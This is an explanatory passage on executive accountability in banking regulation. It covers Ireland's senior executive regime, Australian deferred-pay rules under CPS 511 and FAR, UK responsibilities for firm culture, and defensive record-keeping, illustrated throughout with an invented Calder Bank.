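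Under the 2023 Act, the Central Bank could bring a case against Marsh without first winning one against Calder. It would rely on the statement giving her responsibility for retail lending, the complaints reports, and her failure to ask any questions. Saying that she took no part would no longer help her. Her best defence would be that she had asked the compliance department about the complaints and received a convincing assurance that the policies were suitable. If the emails supported this, she should win. The deputy could also face a case under the common standards, and so could any adviser who knew the policy was useless to the customer.

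This makes a case against Marsh possible but still hard to win. The Central Bank would have to establish what she knew each month and what a reasonable person in her job would have done about it. The PRA had to establish the same things about Carlos Abarca to discipline him over TSB's failed IT migration.

### Court confirmation and the first cases

The Act also gave the people under investigation more protection. A sanction takes effect only when the High Court confirms it, even if the person has admitted the breach and agreed to the penalty. The investigator must send the person a draft report, allow at least seven days for a response, and make no recommendation on the penalty. If the Central Bank drops a case altogether, it must tell the person why, and lack of resources is one of the reasons the Act lists. The Central Bank doesn't have to make that explanation public, so the public might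 learn as little as it did about HBOS.

In October 2026 the Central Bank settled with the Irish arm of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, its fifth settlement under the revised procedure, according to EconoTimes' *Ireland's Central Bank Says Coinbase Case Is Fifth Under Revised Rules* (2026). The penalty still needed confirmation. There appears to be no published case yet against an executive under the conduct standards or the duty of responsibility. That is weak evidence about the law, since the duty is little more than two years old and the tracker investigations took much longer.

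The Central Bank's record under its older powers is a better guide to the difficulties ahead. In March 2026 the High Court refused to confirm a ban on CD, an unnamed senior person at a fund management company. It found that unfair procedures had irretrievably tainted the investigation and the decision, and it declined to send the case back, according to Mondaq's *Central Bank Enforcement*. The ban rested on a power from 2010, but the new sanctions also need the court's confirmation. A case against an executive like Marsh could therefore fail because of how the regulator handled it, whatever she had done.

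Governor Gabriel Makhlouf told a parliamentary committee in July that the Central Bank would implement the judgment. A week later, the bank commissioned Josephine Feehily, a former head of the tax authority, to independently review its enforcement work. She is to examine how the bank selects cases, how long they take, and how its enforcement staff work with supervisors and lawyers. She is due to report by 31 January 2027.

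In 2024 Andrea Enria, formerly the ECB's chief banking supervisor, reviewed how the Central Bank approves candidates for senior posts, after an appeals tribunal had criticised the bank's handling of an application. Mondaq's *Fitness & Probity Review* reports that by June 2026 the Central Bank had implemented all twelve of his recommendations, including the creation of a central unit to assess candidates.

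### The plan to shorten the list of roles

The Central Bank made only small changes to its list of pre-approval functions in February 2026, removing two roles and adding heads of safeguarding at payment and crypto firms. It postponed a fuller revision to coincide with a review of SEAR, due in 2027 according to Mondaq's *Further Amendments Made To Central Bank Of Ireland's Pre-Approval Controlled Functions List*. By November it planned to cut the number of roles needing approval by 60%, after an external review found the Irish list significantly longer than those of other countries, according to the Irish Times' *Central Bank plans 60% cut in finance roles requiring pre-vetting* (2026).

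Under the similar UK plans, managers who no longer needed approval would keep the duty of responsibility, but the Irish Act gives that duty only to people in pre-approval functions. Unless the government also amended the Act, anyone whose role came off the list would no longer be vetted or have the duty. They would still have to meet the additional conduct standards if they had significant influence over the firm. Removing specialist titles that few SEAR firms use would change little, but if heads of business lines came off the list, responsibility for retail lending would move above Marsh, as it would under the UK proposals.

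## Deferred pay and risk outcomes under Australia's CPS 511

Australian regulators cannot fine an executive merely for failing to take reasonable steps, so the most likely financial penalty is a smaller bonus. FAR requires every firm to hold back part of each accountable person's bonus for at least four years, and to cut the bonus if that person breaches their duties. CPS 511, APRA's standard on pay, sets stricter requirements for the largest firms. It took effect for large banks in January 2023, for large insurers and pension trustees that July, and for all other firms APRA supervises in January 2024.

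A firm can impose this penalty without a court case because it still holds the money. Suppose Calder Bank were Australian and Ruth Reid, whose accountability statement covers financial crime, let the money-laundering checks lapse. Her contract makes her bonus depend partly on how she manages risk. If the board decides that she managed it badly, it pays her less, and if she disagrees, she has to sue the bank. The UK's Parliamentary Commission had wanted executives to have to prove that they had acted reasonably. A deferred bonus puts them in a similar position by contract, although their own board judges their conduct.

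A board can cut an executive's bonus by awarding less at the end of the year, by cancelling a bonus it has awarded but not yet paid (malus), or by recovering money the executive has already received (clawback). Clawback is the hardest, because the executive may have spent the money or paid tax on it and may refuse to return it. A board's practical power to cut a bonus therefore depends on how much of it the board has deferred and for how long.

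### Financial and non-financial measures

CPS 511 also governs how executives earn bonuses. A bank that rewards only profit encourages the risk-taking for which it later cuts pay through malus. Firms must therefore give "material weight" to non-financial measures, such as customer complaints, breaches and audit findings, when they set performance-related pay.

APRA's first draft of CPS 511, in July 2019, would have limited financial measures to 50% of the criteria for variable pay, according to AICD's *APRA remuneration standard*. It would also have deferred some chief executives' bonuses for up to seven years and allowed clawback for up to four years after payment. After industry feedback, APRA replaced the cap with a looser "material weight" requirement and a risk and conduct modifier that could reduce a bonus to zero. Investor Daily's *APRA opens consult on edited remuneration standard*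 described this as a move towards principles, with stricter requirements for larger and more complex firms.

There was a good case for dropping the cap. Profit is audited, while a board can score "customer outcomes" generously, so a fixed 50% share for non-financial measures could have made bonuses easier to earn. The right balance also differs between a trading business and a mortgage lender. But without the cap, the rule is harder to enforce, because nobody can say exactly when a weight becomes material.

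APRA saw this difficulty when it reviewed how 39 firms were preparing for the standard. Its *Findings from CPS 511 pre-implementation review* (2023) reported that many firms struggled to explain how their chosen measures would lead to better behaviour. Some relied on the power to cut bonuses to satisfy the rule on the weight of non-financial measures, although APRA wanted firms to reward good risk management as well as punish bad. At Calder, a survey asking customers whether they would recommend the bank could count as a non-financial measure, but it would not show whether the payment checks worked. APRA preferred specific, measurable criteria that executives knew at the start of the year, and warned against leaving the whole decision to the board's discretion.

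### How long executives must wait

CPS 511 sets minimum deferral periods only for "significant financial institutions", which for banks generally means those with more than A$20 billion in assets. FAR's deferral rule covers firms of every size.

| Rule and person | Share of bonus deferred | Minimum period | Earliest instalment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPS 511: chief executive | 60% | Six years | After four years |
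| CPS 511: senior manager or executive director | 40% | Five years | After four years |
| CPS 511: highly paid material risk-taker | 40% | Four years | After two years |
| FAR: any accountable person | 40% | Four years | None before the end |

Highly paid material risk-takers rank below the top executives, earn about A$1 million a year or more, and do work that could seriously affect the firm. Most are not accountable persons, so CPS 511 covers people whom FAR does not. Under both rules, the deferral period usually starts at the beginning of the year in which the executive earned the bonus, so a four-year deferral ends roughly three years after the award.

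The same deferred pay can count towards both CPS 511 and FAR, so the two requirements do not add up to 100% for a chief executive. APRA and ASIC explain that a large firm that follows CPS 511 will in most cases meet FAR's rule too. One exception would be an accountable person whom the firm treated only as a highly paid risk-taker under CPS 511. CPS 511 would let the firm pay a first instalment after two years, but FAR would require it to hold back the full 40% for four years.

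FAR exempts deferred amounts below A$50,000, which means bonuses below A$125,000. It also exempts unregistered stand-ins who are filling a temporary or unforeseen vacancy.

### What can trigger a cut

CPS 511 lists five grounds for reducing variable pay:

- misconduct that leads to significant adverse outcomes
- a significant failure of risk management
- a significant breach of accountability, fitness or compliance obligations
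- a significant error or misstatement in the information used to set the bonus
- significant adverse outcomes for customers or other people the firm deals with

Under CPS 511, a bonus reduction must be in proportion to the severity of the problem and can cut the bonus to zero. Large firms must also be able to claw back bonuses from their most senior and highly paid staff for at least two years after payment. The Financial Accountability Regime (FAR) requires a reduction only when an accountable person has failed in their obligations, and it does not require clawback.

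The CPS 511 grounds are wider because some of them apply when something has gone wrong, even if the executive breached no legal duty. If Calder charged customers unlawful fees, its board could cut Anna Marsh's bonus for the harm to customers even if it was unsure whether she had breached FAR. If the board concluded that she had, the bank would have to report the breach and the cut to the regulators. Otherwise the cut could stay private, apart from what the bank has to publish.

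ANZ's *CPS 511 Remuneration Disclosure* (2025) describes how one of Australia's four major banks decides the consequences of serious failures. Its pay, risk and audit committees meet jointly to review the year's most serious failures, using a report from the chief risk officer, the head of human resources and the head of internal audit. The board then decides the consequences for the chief executive and the executive committee, who leave the room when their own pay is discussed. For less senior staff, a group chaired by the chief executive reviews the failures. Consequences range from counselling to malus, with clawback and dismissal for the most serious cases.

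Firms must publish such a disclosure every year. The figures are mostly averages for groups of staff, so a reader can see that a firm cut its senior managers' pay but usually not whose pay it cut or for which failure. Listed banks' annual reports name their top executives and give more detail.

### A bonus of A$2 million

Suppose Calder's chief executive earns a bonus of A$2 million for year one. In the middle of year three, a serious risk failure comes to light and the board cancels half of the unpaid portion.

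| | Large bank, under CPS 511 and FAR | Smaller bank, under FAR alone |
|---|---|---|
| Paid soon after year one | A$800,000 | A$1.2 million |
| Deferred | A$1.2 million | A$800,000 |
| Payment of the deferred part | A$400,000 after each of years four, five and six | A$800,000 after year four |
| Loss from a 50% cut in year three | A$600,000 | A$400,000 |
| Loss from a 50% cut in the middle of year five | A$400,000 | Nothing |

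A "50% cut" to the deferred part therefore costs the chief executive 30% of the original bonus at the large bank and 20% at the smaller one. To take back half of the whole A$2 million, the large bank could cancel A$1 million of the deferred money and still owe the executive A$200,000. The smaller bank would have to cancel all A$800,000 of its deferred money and recover A$200,000 it had already paid, if the contract allowed it.

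The last row matters because many failures take years to emerge, as Westpac's late reports of international transfers did. If a chief executive's decisions in year one caused a loss in year five, the smaller bank would already have paid the whole bonus. Under CPS 511, two-thirds of the deferred part would still be at stake.

### The shorter period in the UK

The UK has moved in the opposite direction. In October 2025 the PRA and the FCA reduced the minimum deferral for senior managers' bonuses from seven years to four, counted from the award. They also let banks pay the first instalment after one year instead of three. The PRA presented the change as part of an effort to make the UK more competitive while keeping pay linked to risk.

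If Calder's British chief executive had a bonus deferred on the shortest permitted schedule, three of the four instalments would have been paid by the middle of year five, and the board could cancel only the remaining quarter of the deferred money. Under the old rule, it could have cancelled four-fifths. The four-year period now resembles FAR's, but FAR is stricter because it bans instalments before the four years are up.

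One argument for shorter deferral is that an executive may value money due in seven years at much less than its face value, and may ask for a larger bonus to compensate. The threat of cancelling a distant payment might also influence today's decisions less than the threat of cancelling next year's. But with shorter deferral, British boards will more often have to rely on clawback when a problem emerges late.

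### Cuts at ANZ and Macquarie

ANZ made the clearest large cut to executive bonuses. In September 2025 it agreed to pay A$240 million in penalties after ASIC investigated widespread misconduct, including the bank's handling of a A$14 billion government bond sale. AAP's *Ex-ANZ execs lose bonus millions after record fine* reported that the former chief executive, Shayne Elliott, lost A$13.5 million in bonuses for 2024 and 2025, and that he and other executives lost A$32 million in total. The Nightly's *ANZ Bank hits leadership team where it hurts* put the total at A$33.4 million, including A$3.5 million lost by Mark Whelan, the head of institutional banking, and A$1.75 million by Farhan Faruqi, the chief financial officer.

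The board used two of the three tools. It awarded no short-term bonuses for the year to executives in the Australian leadership team, except those in acting roles. It also cancelled some of the long-term pay Elliott was due to receive in 2025 and 2026, according to FilingReader's *ANZ to vigorously defend ex-CEO's pay claim* (2025). ANZ said that CPS 511 required it to link pay to risk and to reconsider this each year before releasing deferred shares.

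Elliott sued in December 2025. He accepted the need for accountability but argued that the bank had broken a clear agreement about the terms of his departure, as MPA's *Shayne Elliott drops ANZ legal fight over $13.5m bonus* reports. He later withdrew the case. ANZ paid him nothing, and each side paid its own costs, according to ANZ's *Update on former CEO's legal action*. Because he withdrew, no court decided whether a board can rely on CPS 511 to withhold money that an exit agreement seems to promise. The practical lesson for other banks is that every exit agreement should state the board's power to reduce deferred pay.

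His actual pay for his last year was still A$5.274 million, according to The Nightly's *ANZ receives second strike against remuneration report after nearly one third of shareholders vote no*. At the annual meeting, 32.36% of votes went against ANZ's pay report, according to Reuters (2025). The Edge Singapore reported that Glass Lewis, which advises shareholders on how to vote, had objected to "insufficient remuneration consequences".

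At Macquarie, another large Australian bank, the board cut chief executive Shemara Wikramanayake's share of profits by 25% to A$21 million in its 2026 results, which implies she would otherwise have received about A$7 million more. The cut reflected regulatory problems, including allegations of misreporting at least 73 million short sales over 15 years. Her total pay still rose from A$24 million to A$26.5 million because the bank's profit had risen by 30%, according to Head Topics' *Macquarie Group Reduces Profit Share for Key Senior Leaders Amid Regulatory Backlash*.

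### Whether boards use the power often enough

Before BEAR began, APRA's chairman, Wayne Byres, said banks had often cut the pay of junior staff after a failure without matching cuts for the executives above them. He said senior executives seemed "somewhat insulated from the consequences of poor risk outcomes", as reported in Money Management's *When bank executives escape punitive pay cuts*.

The first CPS 511 disclosures suggest that this pattern has changed and that pay cuts now get larger with seniority. Guerdon Associates' *Bank, insurer and super fund APRA disclosures shed light on pay practices* (2026), an analysis by a pay consultancy, covers 28 large institutions. Five of them cut their chief executive's pay, by an average of 128% of fixed pay. Thirteen cut senior managers' pay, by an average of 11% of fixed pay, and five cut the pay of ordinary material risk-takers, by 2%.

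Because the averages cover only five firms, one very large cut such as Elliott's could account for most of the 128%. For senior managers, 11% of average fixed pay is about A$70,000, while their average variable pay was about A$860,000, so they would probably notice such a cut but not find it painful.

It is hard to say whether five pay cuts among 28 chief executives in a year is too few, because nobody has published how many failures deserved a cut. The other 23 firms may have managed risk well, or their boards may have been lenient. Regulators are better placed to judge because firms must report to them both breaches by accountable persons and any resulting pay cuts. Publishing both totals would address much of the objection that cuts are too rare.

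The timing of the known cuts is more worrying, because ANZ and Macquarie both acted after problems had become public. ANZ's board was also under pressure from shareholders. In 2024 the bank reduced Elliott's bonus by an amount that Glass Lewis put at just 10% of his overall pay, according to The Star's *ANZ slashes outgoing CEO’s bonus again* (2024). After 38% of votes went against the pay report, he gave up a long-term bonus worth A$3.2 million, Reuters reported. A second vote above 25% against the pay report the next year would force a vote on whether to replace the board. It is therefore unclear how much of the 2025 cut was due to CPS 511 and how much to angry shareholders.

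A failure that only the bank knows about would be a better test. APRA's review tested firms on three hypothetical cases, including one that the bank itself discovered. In this case, an assurance review of home loans found that staff had relied on fraudulent documents from a mortgage broker when judging that some borrowers could repay. The banker involved had a close personal relationship with the broker, and the home lending team had not followed the bank's controls. Some customers had received loans they could not afford, and putting this right cost more than A$10 million. Almost all the firms had made good progress in designing a process for cutting pay, but APRA found that the processes lacked rigour when it tested them against the cases. The stronger firms had scales linking the size of a cut to the severity of the incident. APRA examined 15 firms in detail, including ANZ and Macquarie,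 but did not publish results for each firm.

A board can also have a principled reason for making a small cut. In 2026 the South African bank FirstRand cut its chief executive's R25.3 million bonus by R1.3 million, about 5%, over car-loan commissions at its British business. It had set aside R17.7 billion for the matter. According to The Citizen's *FirstRand trims exec bonuses over 'UK motor commission matter'*, the bank reasoned that harm to shareholders does not by itself show that managers were to blame, and that accountability should depend on what they did or failed to do. UK regulators apply much the same idea when they look for personal culpability. But a board judging its own colleagues this way can nearly always find a reason to be lenient, and FirstRand's shareholders had no independent finding to compare with the board's.

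### Whether firms raise fixed pay instead

Firms could undo the effect of these rules by paying executives more in salary, which no one can defer or cancel. In 2014 the EU began limiting bankers' bonuses to the size of their fixed pay, or twice that with shareholders' approval, and banks responded by raising fixed pay. The PRA and the FCA abolished the limit in the UK in 2023, partly because it had left less pay at risk when something went wrong. CPS 511 gives firms a weaker reason to raise salaries, since it delays bonuses without limiting their size. Even so, Guerdon Associates had warned in *APRA releases revised draft remuneration regulation for banks, insurers and superannuation funds* that long deferral would put regulated firms at a disadvantage in hiring.

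The 2026 disclosures give this objection little support. The median rise in fixed pay was 4% for every group of staff. If firms were compensating executives for deferral with higher fixed pay, the largest rises should appear at listed companies, where bonuses and other variable pay make up 67% of the average chief executive's package. But the median rise for chief executives at listed companies was 3%, compared with 8% at unlisted commercial firms and 6% at superannuation funds and mutuals. Macquarie left Wikramanayake's fixed pay at A$1.5 million in the year it cut her profit share.

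The figures cover only one year, and some groups contain just five chief executives. Large banks had been under CPS 511 since 2023 and could have adjusted salaries before then. The figures also lack a comparison with similar companies outside APRA's supervision. The data make a large, continuing shift to fixed pay unlikely at listed firms, but cannot rule out an earlier shift.

The way executives are already paid may limit CPS 511 more than any reaction to it. At listed firms, the average chief executive had about A$5.8 million of variable pay, so deferring 60% would put about A$3.5 million at risk. At superannuation funds and mutuals, where almost three-quarters of the package is fixed, the same deferral would put about A$500,000 at risk. APRA found that firms with little or no variable pay rely on other consequences, such as coaching, performance plans and withholding salary rises. Deferral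 has even less influence on someone whose wealth is mainly shares they already own, such as the founder of an AI company.

A board that wants to protect an executive can also award a larger bonus before cutting it, which is less obvious than raising salary. The published cut would look severe, but the executive's total pay would barely change. To detect this, shareholders would need to know how the board set the starting amount, and CPS 511 leaves much of that to the board's judgement.

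## Naming one executive as responsible for firm culture

A board can cut an executive's bonus over a failed control or an overcharged customer. It is harder to hold anyone to account for the habits that allow such failures, like staff keeping quiet about problems or managers praising sales without asking how people made them. UK rules nevertheless require most banks to name the people responsible for the firm's culture, so the accountability regime covers the same subject as culture supervision.

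### What the rules say

Two of the prescribed responsibilities in the PRA rulebook concern culture. One is "leading the development of the firm's culture" by the board "as a whole". The other is "overseeing the adoption of the firm's culture" in everyday management. An older version of the PRA's *Prescribed Responsibilities* shows that the wording of this second responsibility has not changed since 2016.

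A bank can give the leading role only to someone who oversees the bank from the board, such as the chair, the senior independent director or the chair of a main committee, and banks usually choose the chair. Most senior managers can take the daily management role, though not those who hold SMF18, the catch-all function. Banks usually give it to the chief executive. At Calder Bank, the head of human resources commissions the staff survey and probably knows more about the culture than anyone, but she could not take the role if SMF18 were her only function.

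These rules do not cover banks with assets of £250 million or less, credit unions or the UK branches of foreign banks. The FCA's separate list, in *SYSC 24 Senior managers and certification regime*, has no entry for culture, so a large asset manager that only the FCA supervises does not have to name anyone as responsible for it.

The PRA's text also does not specify what the culture should be. Under a literal reading, a chief executive who spread an aggressive sales culture because the board wanted one would have complied. The standard for judging a culture has to come from other rules, mainly the Conduct Rules and those on treating customers fairly.

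Ireland's version covers more, at least in the March 2023 draft in Better Regulation's *General Prescribed Responsibilities* (2023). The person who leads the board's work on culture is also responsible for procedures on conflicts of interest that could harm consumers. A separate responsibility, embedding the conduct standards throughout the firm, is easier to check because the standards are written down and a regulator can test whether staff know them.

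Australia's BEAR, by contrast, listed ten responsibilities that included human resources but not culture, so the regulator would have to rely on executives' general duties or the pay rules to deal with a bad culture.

### Whether the responsibilities will survive

The FCA plans to delete most of its own prescribed responsibilities, but this cannot remove the two on culture, which are on the PRA's list. The PRA also wants to shorten its list to reduce duplication and complexity, according to the National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026), but the summary does not specify which responsibilities would go. The two on culture may look like duplication, because a chief executive already answers for running the whole bank. But keeping them would take little work, since they involve no annual process like certification.

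If the PRA did drop them, a regulator could still argue that running a bank includes looking after its culture. The argument would be weaker against a chair, who does not run the business and personally leads only a few things, including culture.

### What a breach would look like

Failing in a prescribed responsibility is not itself an offence. The responsibility defines what a person answers for, but the regulator must bring a case under a Conduct Rule or the duty of responsibility. The duty is hard to apply to culture because it requires a breach by the bank, and no rule simply prohibits a bad culture. The regulator would need a more specific breach, such as unlawful fees. The duty also covers only people who managed the activity in which the breach occurred, and a chair could argue that leading a board's discussions is not managing an activity. The Conduct Rules have neither requirement.

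Proof would still be difficult. Thousands of people produce a bank's culture, and most of them take their cues from a line manager whom the chief executive may never have met. There is also no agreed way to measure culture. Staff survey scores can fall because of redundancies, and a frightened team can score well because its members don't believe the survey is anonymous.

Habits that formed under one chief executive may not cause a scandal until the next is in charge. The records should at least last long enough to show who was responsible at the time, because a bank must keep each old statement of responsibilities for ten years. Travers Smith reports that the October proposals would keep this period for banks, while firms that only the FCA supervises would have to keep their statements for six years.

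Despite these difficulties, a regulator can prove what an executive did with the information they had. In its case against TSB's Carlos Abarca, the PRA did not have to show that asking the supplier better questions would have prevented the disruption. A culture case would probably take the same form and examine how the executive responded to warnings.

### Two chief executives at Calder Bank

Suppose Martin Lowe is Calder's chief executive. Every year a survey asks staff whether they could report wrongdoing without harming their careers. About 70% of staff across the bank say they could, but in the arrears team the figure falls from 60% to 45% to 35% over three years. Each year the head of human resources sends Lowe the results and asks for money to find out why the team's figure is low, and each year he postpones the decision. Calder then discovers that the team has charged customers unlawful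 fees for two years and that four employees knew.

The fees would establish Calder's breach. Emails would show that Lowe received the results three times and never asked about them. He could argue that the scores fell because of a reorganisation, but he never checked whether this was true. He could also argue that he had delegated the matter to the head of human resources. A&O Shearman reports that the FCA wants to clarify how far managers may rely on their delegates, but this defence looks weak under any version of the guidance, because she had asked him for a decision that only he could make. A case under the Conduct Rules would have a good chance. His responsibility for culture would help the FCA because it covers the whole bank, including a team that nobody else's statement mentions.

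If no fees had been discovered, the same survey results would probably lead only to a difficult meeting with supervisors. The bank would have committed no breach, so the FCA would have to argue that ignoring a survey is itself a failure to control the business.

Priya Nair replaces Lowe. Within three months she has an outside firm interview the arrears team, replaces two managers, removes a bonus target for fees collected and hires an independent company to run the bank's whistleblowing line. A year later, 58% of the team say they could speak up. Calder's auditors then find that mortgage advisers at one branch have been inflating customers' incomes on loan applications. The practice began under Lowe and continued for Nair's first 18 months in charge. One adviser had reported it through the new line, but the company passed the report to the branch manager, who closed it.

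Calder has broken the rules again, and Nair is responsible for its culture, but she should be able to defend herself because she looked for information, spent money and changed the incentives. The PRA also considers how long a person had been in the role and how much time they had to act, so the same facts would look much worse in her sixth year. Her defence is weakest on the whistleblowing line, where a regulator would ask whether she had checked where reports went or had simply accepted the supplier's word, as Abarca did.

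Misconduct occurred under both of them, and the outcome depends on how they responded to warnings. In practice, the culture responsibility can be enforced as a duty to look into signs of trouble, but hardly as a duty to have a good culture. Awkwardly, this makes Lowe easier to punish because Calder ran a survey. A chief executive who cancelled the survey would leave less evidence, but would struggle to justify cancelling it if their own statement covered culture.

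### Arguments about naming a person

The practical argument for naming one executive is that somebody has to ask for the data, pay for the work and answer to the supervisor. Human resources holds the exit interviews, compliance holds the whistleblowing reports and the business units hold the customer complaints. Only a very senior person can make all three hand over these records. Work on culture earns no revenue, so it tends to lose out when departments compete for money.

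A named executive also makes culture supervision more effective. When the Central Bank of Ireland told five banks to submit action plans after its 2018 review, somebody at each bank had to see that the plan was carried out. Once a supervisor has written to the responsible executive that staff are afraid to speak up, the regulator has a dated record of what that executive knew. This could make executives more guarded with culture supervisors. Naming the chief executive mainly adds a written record that culture is part of the job, since a chief executive already controls the budget and reads the supervisor's letters.

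Critics say the responsibility is symbolic, because a bank can satisfy it with a values statement, a training course and a slide for the board. There is little evidence either way. Buzzacott's *Culture, conduct, and accountability* reports that respondents to an FCA discussion paper agreed that the SMCR improves firm culture. But they were judging the whole regime, and it is hard to know how much of any improvement came from two lines in the PRA's list. The best reply to the critics is that even a symbolic responsibility can become useful after a failure. Lowe's statement of responsibilities, for example, would prevent him from claiming that the survey was a matter for human resources.

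Others object that regulators cannot enforce a responsibility for culture. Regulators appear never to have used the duty of responsibility, and none of the published penalties against senior managers rests on a failure to look after culture. The closest is Jes Staley's fine for trying to identify a whistleblower at Barclays. His attempt could easily have discouraged other staff from speaking up, but regulators did not need a culture responsibility to punish him. However, supervisors can also apply pressure without fines. They can require a chief executive to explain bad survey results every quarter, and can consider the answers when that person next needs approval for a senior role.

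The strongest objection to naming one person is that everyone else may feel less responsible. If culture belongs to the chief executive, a branch manager may feel free to ignore it. The rules guard against this to some extent. The Conduct Rules still apply to the branch manager, and the chair has to lead work by the board "as a whole". The PRA (2026), in its statement on individual accountability in banking, also refers to a separate statement on the responsibilities of boards. The PRA's list assigns pay policy, whistleblowing and the training of senior managers, all of which shape culture, to named people. But this divides the work among so many people that they could again use collective responsibility as an excuse unless one of them has to coordinate it.

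The gap is largest just below the top, among people like Anna Marsh who run a division. They have more influence than the chief executive over what staff think they can get away with. As an SMF18 holder, Marsh cannot take prescribed responsibilities, but her bank can still write the culture of retail lending into her statement of responsibilities. If the FCA abolishes SMF18, she would no longer have a statement. Legal 500's *Significant Changes To The Senior Managers And Certification Regime* (2026) notes that many firms have found the function useful for making people with real influence over a business personally accountable for it.

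### Bullying and harassment

Regulators have a clearer basis for acting on non-financial misconduct, which means serious wrongdoing at work that is not about money, such as bullying, harassment and violence. The FCA set out its policy in *Tackling non-financial misconduct in financial services*, and the rules took effect on 1 September 2026. They mainly align other financial firms with banks, whose Conduct Rules already covered serious cases.

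This kind of misconduct is easier to prove than a bad culture because it leaves an incident, a date, a complainant and usually the decision of an internal investigation. Suppose Calder's most successful mortgage adviser attracts five complaints of bullying in four years. Calder pays two of the complainants to settle and then promotes him. The FCA could pursue the adviser for bullying. If the chief executive knew about the complaints and approved the promotion, the FCA could also ask why someone responsible for culture did so. The promotion would have taught colleagues that high sales excuse bad conduct, and the personnel file would be better evidence of this than a survey.

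However, the rules cover only part of a bank's culture. A bank where everyone is polite can still mis-sell insurance or take customers off their tracker mortgages. Complaint figures are also easy to misread. If complaints at Calder doubled after Nair changed the whistleblowing line, that might mean staff had started to trust it. A chief executive judged on having few complaints would have a reason to discourage them.

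The October proposals would also reduce how much misconduct firms report to regulators. Firms must currently report a Conduct Rule breach by an ordinary employee when it leads to a formal written warning. The FCA would raise the threshold to a final written warning or dismissal and give firms up to 14 months to report it, according to two National Law Review accounts of the changes. The PRA would still want firms to report suspensions, dismissals and pay cuts within seven business days for people in roles that currently need certification.

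Higher reporting thresholds make sense for isolated minor incidents, from which a regulator learns little. But several lesser warnings in one team can be the first sign that managers tolerate bullying. A culture supervisor looking for that pattern would have to ask the bank for its disciplinary files.

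## Defensive record-keeping and risk aversion

Raising the threshold for reporting misconduct would cut some of the paperwork that regulators demand, but executives also keep defensive records, which they write mainly to protect themselves. To punish a senior manager for poor oversight, a regulator must show that the manager did not take reasonable steps, so a manager who fears a case wants proof of every step.

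### Why a reasonable-steps standard produces paper

Suppose David Okoro, chief operations officer at the invented Calder Bank, phones the IT supplier before a software update, asks hard questions and gets good answers. If the update goes wrong and investigators arrive four years later, the call will help his defence only if he wrote down what was said. If he skips the call and files a letter of assurance from the supplier, he will know less about the update but have a better record to show investigators. Most of the factors on the FCA's list, such as getting adequate reports and taking expert advice, produce documents, and those documents can exist without anyone having thought about what they say.

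The open wording of the standard adds to the demand. About three years after the regime began, FCA staff interviewed 45 people at 15 banks and building societies for the *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report*. Many senior managers worried about what "reasonable steps" meant in their business, were reluctant to say what good practice looked like, and wanted more guidance. The FCA replied that an exhaustive list was neither possible nor helpful. Jon Fisher, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, told the firm's news service Out-Law that managers naturally wanted to know how to comply without being "unnecessarily cautious".

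An executive who does not know how many records are enough has good reason to keep them all. The bank pays the staff who prepare and store the records, while the executive bears the consequences if one is missing. Advisers address this personal risk as its own subject; for example, *Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (Berman, 2019), a law firm's briefing on reasonable steps, covers "managing personal risk" separately from what regulators expect.

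### An illustration of the incentive

The figures here are invented to show how the incentive works. Anna Marsh, who runs Calder's retail lending, can launch a loan product that would gain the bank £10 million but has a 2% chance of breaking the rules and costing other people £100 million. The average cost to others is £2 million, so society would gain £8 million on average.

Marsh would receive 1% of the gain, or £100,000, as a bonus. If the product broke the rules, she would lose £6 million in fines, cancelled bonuses and future earnings. At a 2% chance, that risk costs her £120,000 on average, which is more than the bonus, so she refuses to launch.

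If she could compile a file good enough to halve her personal loss, her average cost would fall to £60,000 and she would launch the product, although the chance of harm would not change. A test of the product that halved the chance of a breach would reduce her average cost by the same amount.

| | Chance of a breach | Marsh's loss if it happens | Her average cost | Her decision | Society's average gain |
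|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No file | 2% | £6 million | £120,000 | Refuses | None |
| Good file | 2% | £3 million | £60,000 | Launches | £8 million |
| Real test, no file | 1% | £6 million | £60,000 | Launches | £9 million, less the cost of the test |

The test is worth £1 million more to society than the file, but Marsh has no reason to prefer the test. If the file is quicker to produce, she will choose it.

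In this example the file does some good because it lets a worthwhile product go ahead, but it could equally help a harmful one. If the chance of a breach were 12%, society would lose £2 million on average from the launch. But if a very strong file limited Marsh's loss to £500,000, her average cost would again be £60,000, and she would launch.

Marsh is too cautious without a file because she would bear 6% of the harm, or £6 million, and receive only 1% of the gain. She refuses any product with more than about a 1.7% chance of a breach, while society would accept up to 10%. If she bore 1% of the harm, or £1 million, her limit would also be 10%. This assumes that every breach has personal consequences for her. If only one in six did, £6 million would be the right amount.

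The UK has published nine penalties in ten years, which suggests that fines alone should not make executives this cautious. The closest comparison to Marsh is Carlos Abarca of TSB, who was fined £81,620. A 2% chance of a fine that size is an expected loss of about £1,600. Losing a career is the greater danger, and detailed records give limited protection against that. Brian Hartzer resigned from Westpac within a week of the money-laundering allegations, long before anyone could have examined his records.

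Legally, an executive who took reasonable steps should lose nothing. The £6 million therefore partly reflects Marsh's fear that a regulator who knows the outcome will judge her steps harshly.

### When accountability improves thinking

The calculation treats Marsh's judgement as fixed, but expecting to justify a decision can change how a person makes it. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the experimental research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse. They concluded that only some kinds of accountability lead people to think harder and more self-critically.

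Accountability works best when people learn, before they have formed an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience should also be well informed, interested in accuracy and in how the person reached the decision, and have a legitimate reason to ask. In *Accountability and risk governance* (2020), an article for the Risk Coalition, Elizabeth Sheedy of Macquarie University explains that people do not want to look foolish, so they examine more information and try to anticipate counterarguments, which reduces overconfidence and groupthink.

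People who already know what their audience thinks can save effort by agreeing with it. Tetlock assumes in *Accountability* that people want the approval of those they answer to. *Do the Right Thing* tested staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about advertising copy, and found that accountability sometimes led them to emphasise what their main audiences would accept over what was most accurate. An advertising meeting differs greatly from a lending decision, but a bank executive who knows which phrases the compliance department likes faces a similar temptation.

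People who learn only after making a choice that they must justify it tend to look for reasons they were right. If Marsh starts her file when complaints arrive, she will probably collect evidence that supports her approval. She would think more clearly if she wrote down her reasons, and the case against them, before approving the product.

Researchers also distinguish process accountability, in which people answer for how they decided, from outcome accountability, in which they answer for the result. In the experiments that Lerner and Tetlock reviewed, process accountability tended to make people weigh evidence more evenly. Outcome accountability could make them keep putting money into a failing project, because only success would justify their original decision.

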